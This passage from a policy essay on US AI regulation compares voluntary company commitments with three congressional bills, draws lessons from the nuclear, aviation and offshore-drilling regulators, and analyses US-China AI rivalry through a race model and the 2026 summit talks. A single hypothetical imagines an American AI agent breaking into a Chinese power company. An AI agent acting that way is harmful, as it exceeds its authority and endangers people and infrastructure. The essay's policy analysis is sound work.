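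These deadlines make it easier than the September text did to see whether a company has kept its word. But none of them has passed, so they are not yet evidence of compliance. Hiring an auditor only starts an audit, and the companies have set no deadline for finishing one. The auditors may be in place a month before there are minimum standards to check against, and each company will choose its own auditor, as the Gujarat factories did before the pollution experiment.

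A more useful test would be whether an auditor found a serious fault, whether anyone outside the company learned of it, and whether the company delayed a model until it had fixed the fault. The December commitments do not require companies to disclose such faults or to delay models while they fix them.

### The binding bills before Congress

Three bills before Congress would go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, unlike the draft that Trahan and Obernolte circulated in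 June, which would have blocked many state AI laws for three years.

| | Who checks the models or controls | Power to stop a release | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | Company staff and an auditor the company hires | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models | No direct limit |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Company needs approval before release | No direct limit |
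| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary can block unacceptably dangerous models | Government can make companies set limits on capability growth and keep to them |

The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so a company would know that the government could stop its model but not exactly what requirements the model had to meet. The SAFE AI Act would set standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which would deal directly with part of the externality. The Act's power to limit capability growth and require human oversight could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

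Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures wouldn't start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, they would start in January 2029.

The bill also has only one Republican supporter. Obernolte, who introduced the original FRONTIER Act and promised that it would preserve American leadership in AI, isn't formally a sponsor of the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. The original is the better example of a safety bill gaining an ally through the competitiveness frame. So far, that frame hasn't been enough to secure his sponsorship of the revised bill.

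Leading companies want more than the Accord, though not necessarily a regulator that can stop them. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, proposes compulsory government tests before the most capable models are released, annual outside audits, and a permanent, better-funded CAISI. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and developers would still decide whether to release their models. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. That rule would give companies a reason to want CAISI underfunded, though OpenAI asks for more funding.

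Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress. The journalist Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the leaked draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. He reads it as a victory for the company's business interests. The draft is in tension with Amodei's public calls for a power to block models, and it suggests that a company can support binding limits in general while resisting those that would constrain it most.

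### The Atomic Energy Commission

Older American agencies have a longer record of both promoting an industry and policing its safety. A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage private nuclear power and to regulate it. A practical reason for combining these jobs was that nearly everyone who understood reactors worked for the commission or its laboratories. Governments face a similar difficulty with AI, because many of the people best able to test frontier models work for the companies that build them.

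In 1957 the commission published a study estimating that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. In the mid-1960s its researchers updated the study for larger reactors and estimated up to 45,000 deaths. The commission kept the update private until 1973, when critics threatened to go to court. At public hearings in 1972, some of its own experts had revealed doubts about the emergency cooling systems it was approving. By then, many people no longer trusted the commission to tell them how safe reactors were.

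Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a separate energy agency took over research and promotion. The split didn't immediately change how regulators thought, because many of them had come from the old commission. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulator.

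The regulator then tightened its requirements for training, control rooms and emergency plans, and the United States hasn't had a comparable reactor accident since. Separating regulation from promotion made it easier to put safety first, but it took an accident to change the rules. The change in mandate wasn't permanent either, since in 2024 Congress told the regulator to revise its mission so that it wouldn't unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power.

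### The Federal Aviation Administration

The law that created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958 required it to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. In May 1996 a fire in the cargo hold of a ValuJet airliner brought the plane down in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, had recommended fire detection and extinguishing systems for such holds after a fire in 1988, but the FAA had decided the cost wasn't justified.

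The board concluded that the crash probably wouldn't have happened if the FAA had followed its advice. It also blamed the airline and its maintenance contractor, who had mishandled the oxygen generators that started the fire. The FAA's decision is the kind that critics of dual mandates expect, but the finding doesn't prove that the agency's duty to promote aviation caused it, because an agency concerned only with safety would also have to weigh costs.

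Congress removed the promotion duty later in 1996, and in 1998 the FAA required the fire systems. Flying became much safer over the following two decades. Better cockpit technology, training and sharing of safety data also contributed, so the change in the law doesn't explain all of the improvement.

Ending the FAA's legal duty to promote aviation also did not prevent the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, and a House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. The agency still depended on the manufacturer's staff and expertise. An AI regulator that relied on auditors hired by developers could have the same problem, even with a clear mandate.

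### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, created in 1982, leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected the government's share of the income and regulated the safety of drilling. The government therefore made money when drilling went ahead, just as it would profit from an AI developer's success if it owned shares in the company.

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. The presidential commission that investigated it found that the federal agency regulating offshore drilling had long put revenue ahead of safety. The agency's budget and expertise hadn't kept up as companies drilled in deeper water. In 1991 it had proposed requiring companies to adopt safety management systems, but after the industry objected, it relied on a voluntary standard for almost twenty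 years. Regulators made these systems compulsory in October 2010.

Like the White House Accord, the voluntary standard was something responsible companies could adopt and officials could cite as progress, but it did little about the companies that most needed to change. Both left open the possibility of a binding rule later.

The government split the agency into separate offices for leasing, revenue and safety within 18 months of the spill. The new safety bureau was no longer responsible for income from leases. But in 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the reorganisation hadn't fixed long-standing weaknesses in investigations, environmental oversight and enforcement.

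### Where to put an AI regulator

These three agencies became famous because something went wrong, so their cases can't show how often dual mandates fail. Other agencies may have balanced both jobs well and never attracted an inquiry. But investigators found similar failures in different industries. Officials withheld an alarming estimate, rejected a precaution as too expensive, or accepted a voluntary standard for years. Separating promotion from regulation removed one reason for such decisions, but the regulators still needed money, experts who didn't depend on the industry, and the will to use their powers.

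The three AI bills would all put their regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American businesses grow. The SAFE AI Act would give its power over the pace of development to CAISI, the center that Lutnick told to resist foreign regulation. A clear legal duty to put safety first and a requirement to publish test results would both help. But the Commerce Secretary, who would decide whether to block a model, would still be responsible for promoting the company that made it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids that conflict because its commissioners don't report to a cabinet secretary.

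## Whether national rivalry helps or blocks risk reduction

A regulator in Washington could block an American company's model, but a similar model from another country could still cause a catastrophe. Supporters of national competition hope that a country trying to win will also make the rest of the world safer. Something like this has happened in clean energy.

### Cheap solar panels cut emissions abroad

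China makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay that applies lessons from climate campaigning to AI. It exported about 46 gigawatts in August 2025, a monthly record at the time. Between 2010 and 2025, the price of panels fell from roughly $2 a watt to about 10 cents, and the average price of a battery pack fell from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour to about $108.

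Pakistan imported some 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, mainly because homes and businesses wanted to escape expensive grid electricity. Carbon Brief has estimated that the clean technology China exported that year will avoid about 4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over its lifetime, while making it emitted about 110 million tonnes. China's own emissions have only recently levelled off, but its effort to dominate these industries has helped other countries cut theirs.

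Rivalry also leads countries to keep some of this technology out. The United States put a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars in 2024, and the EU added duties of up to about 35%. Tariffs raise the cost of electric cars more than the cost of solar farms. If panels cost 10 cents a watt and the rest of a solar farm costs 90 cents, doubling the panel price makes the farm only 10% more expensive, whereas a 100% tariff can nearly double the price of a car.

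Bauer and Wagner point out that the country that is behind in an industry tends to protect its own companies, as the United States has done in clean energy and China in semiconductors. China has also restricted exports of rare earths, which many electric motors and wind turbines need. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that it did so last year in response to American tariffs. The two countries have since pledged to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, mostly uncontroversial ones such as farm products and holiday decorations.

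### AI safety spreads less easily

Safety research can cross borders even more cheaply than solar panels, because a developer in Beijing can read a paper published in San Francisco for free. But people buy solar panels to save money, while adopting a safety technique may add expense, delay a release or reduce performance (a "safety tax"). A refusal to adopt also matters more in AI. When Pakistan installs solar panels, the world benefits whether or not India does the same, but one careless AI developer can account for most of the remaining risk.

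Developers have a strong incentive to copy techniques that make models more capable. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reasoned about as well as one of OpenAI's best, and explained how it had trained the model. Other developers quickly built on the method. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing using open-source AI to win over the rest of the world. These models help people who can't afford closed ones. But users can remove an open model's safety training, and the developer can't recall the model once it's released.

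The effect of national competition therefore depends on which policies a government adopts to win.

| Policy | What it mainly spreads | Likely effect on risk abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit for published safety research | Safety methods | Lower, if foreign developers adopt them |
| Tax credit or procurement preference for certified models | Testing standards | Lower among developers that want American customers |
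| Support for DNA screening and software repair | Defences | Lower, even if some developers are careless |
| Subsidies for data centres and computing power | Capability | Higher, if safety doesn't keep up |
| Removing safety rules to speed up releases | Capability and pressure to hurry | Higher |
| Export controls on chips | Neither, since they hold a rival back | Lower if they slow the rival, but they may increase hostility |

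### How a race makes developers less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a weaker team can win by taking fewer precautions. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

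Suppose everyone knows that the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the second team has to go just below 0.2 to overtake it. It would then have a 20% chance of success, worth 0.2. If it stays behind, there is a 40% chance that the leader succeeds, and the second team values that success at 0.5, so staying behind is also worth 0.2. It has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, however, overtaking would pay. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most

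*s* = Δ/*e*

where Δ is its lead. (If the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.)

The risk also depends on the number of teams and what they know about one another. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the formulas from the model give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
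|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Merging a country's AI labs into a national project might not reduce risk if national rivalry makes the remaining teams more hostile to each other. Armstrong and colleagues find that having fewer teams usually reduces the risk. But suppose five moderately hostile teams merge into two national projects, and rivalry raises the enmity between them from 0.5 to 1. If everyone's capabilities are known, the model gives a 67% chance of disaster both before and after the merger. These figures only illustrate the model.

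*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues that combines features of nuclear rivalry and patent races. This model also found that races between closely matched competitors were particularly dangerous, and that spending on safety could increase the risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

### When a lead allows caution

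The same equation supports the argument for staying ahead. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows the leader a 40% chance of avoiding disaster, and a lead of 0.4 allows an 80% chance. A government that wants its developers to be careful therefore has a reason to help them get further ahead, or to restrict a rival's access to chips.

But the benefit disappears if the policies that widen the lead also raise enmity by the same proportion. If a government doubles the lead by persuading its public that a Chinese victory would be twice as bad, Δ/*e* stays the same. Enmity can also grow on the other side. A government that sees export controls as an attempt to keep it permanently behind may accept bigger risks to catch up.

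The leader also has to use its advantage to be more careful. In the model it does, because it would lose everything in a disaster and a larger lead has no value in itself. A real government may prefer to keep the lead, or may underestimate the danger. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If a developer in second place can cause one too, the leader's caution isn't enough to prevent it.

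A lead is most likely to reduce risk when it is large, hard to copy, and held by a government willing to give some of it up. Racing is most dangerous when rivals are close, hostile and able to gain time by cutting corners. AI is now closer to the second situation because, as Abiri argued, leads last only months. A lead that short could leave time for a few months of testing, but not for years of caution.

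A larger lead could also help a country set the terms of an agreement. In 2024, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in AI and offer to share the benefits with countries that stopped competing. The history of nuclear weapons suggests that rivals may refuse such an offer. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. According to research that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The superpowers agreed on a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons only after each could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the weapons from everyone else.

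### Talking about a race can help start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the dangers of a race from the dangers of talking about one. A real race may lead developers to neglect safety and governments to risk conflict. The rhetoric can cause some of the same harm even if nobody is racing yet, because officials who believe a rival is racing will feel they have to race too. In the model, this rhetoric raises *e*.

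The "missile gap" is a precedent. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful and the United States was well ahead. The United States still built about 1,000 new missiles over the next few years, and the Soviet Union eventually matched them.

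AI companies have promoted the idea of a race with China, partly to avoid regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay against AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen argued that the greatest risk was that "China wins global dominance". Ó hÉigeartaigh is one of the researchers behind the Transformer article. A collection of essays from Cambridge University warns that the race framing could become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

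This is good evidence that companies use the race for their own purposes, but it doesn't show how much the rhetoric changed anyone's behaviour. The two countries also have real conflicts over Taiwan, trade and cyberattacks, which wouldn't go away if politicians described AI differently.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

In 2026 the American government cited competition with China as a reason both for and against cooperation. At the Beijing summit in May, the two delegations discussed how to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent credited the talks to America's lead and thought there would be none if China were ahead. This is the strongest example of the competitiveness frame helping cooperation, though it rests on one side's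 account of the other's motives. Bessent also spoke of rolling out "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" to the world, the kind of offer the Soviet Union distrusted in 1946.

In September, Chinese and US negotiators held an AI dialogue alongside trade talks. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, called the exchanges candid and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Xi then visited Washington, where he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026). They still agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November.

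Trump rejected closer cooperation within days. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". He compared fears about AI to warnings about global warming, which he considers a hoax. On 29 September, the day he signed the Accord with American companies, he said working with Xi on governing AI would make it harder for those companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

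Trump said the United States was ahead "by a lot". Under the leader's-margin argument, such a lead would give the country more room to slow down, but Trump treated it as something to protect. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar argument against domestic rules, warning that if Congress regulated too heavily, "we'll lose the race to China".

Yet the talks continued. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could spread safety practices without giving away a lead, but some are much easier than others. Hatz describes a study by Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing complex safety technology required close technical work and a lot of trust,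 because each side risked revealing secrets. Explaining how to organise a test for biological risks should be fairly easy, but sharing the results would reveal what a country's best AI models can do.

At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Xi called for China and the United States to work together against AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). His statements emphasise shared danger rather than advantage. They also suit China's interests, since a country that is behind in AI gains if the country ahead slows down. They are therefore weak evidence of what China would give up in return.

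Bessent said after the summit that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. He said this had "nothing to do with competition", but also called America's lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Three days before the summit, his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent noted that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls still work, but they, or the fear of them, may also be encouraging China to become self-sufficient.

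The agreements are modest. Neither government has explained how the military understanding will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither has publicly said who will staff the incident channel or what should happen after an alert. The channel could still help prevent a conflict. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could quickly explain that it wasn't an attack, though the channel wouldn't make such a break-in less likely.

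In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Abiri suggests that China and the United States next extend their talks to prevention, meaning what developers must do before they release a system.

### Who would slow down first?

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such an effort would help answer the usual competitive objection that a country slowing down alone will lose.

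In September, Altman and Elon Musk joined Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. Two days later, Trump replied that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). But in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% of Americans said that slowing AI development would be good.

Amodei's November proposals are more limited. Besides the outside testing he asked for in June, he wants compulsory risk assessments, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

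A lead of a few months is about enough to cover a wait of this length. If American developers are six months ahead and Chinese developers don't wait, two waits of 90 days would use up the lead. The loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers learn from American models and a delay could slow them too. American developers might also regain some ground between waits. But if the delays were repeated or longer, American developers would eventually lose their lead unless China slowed down as well.

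An agreement on waiting would be hard to check. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether a model inside is helping to design its successor. The tools requested in the July letter would have to let each country confirm that the other was waiting, without revealing how either country's models work. Until such tools exist, Congress could require a short wait and allow a longer one only if China adopted the same rule and let outsiders verify compliance.
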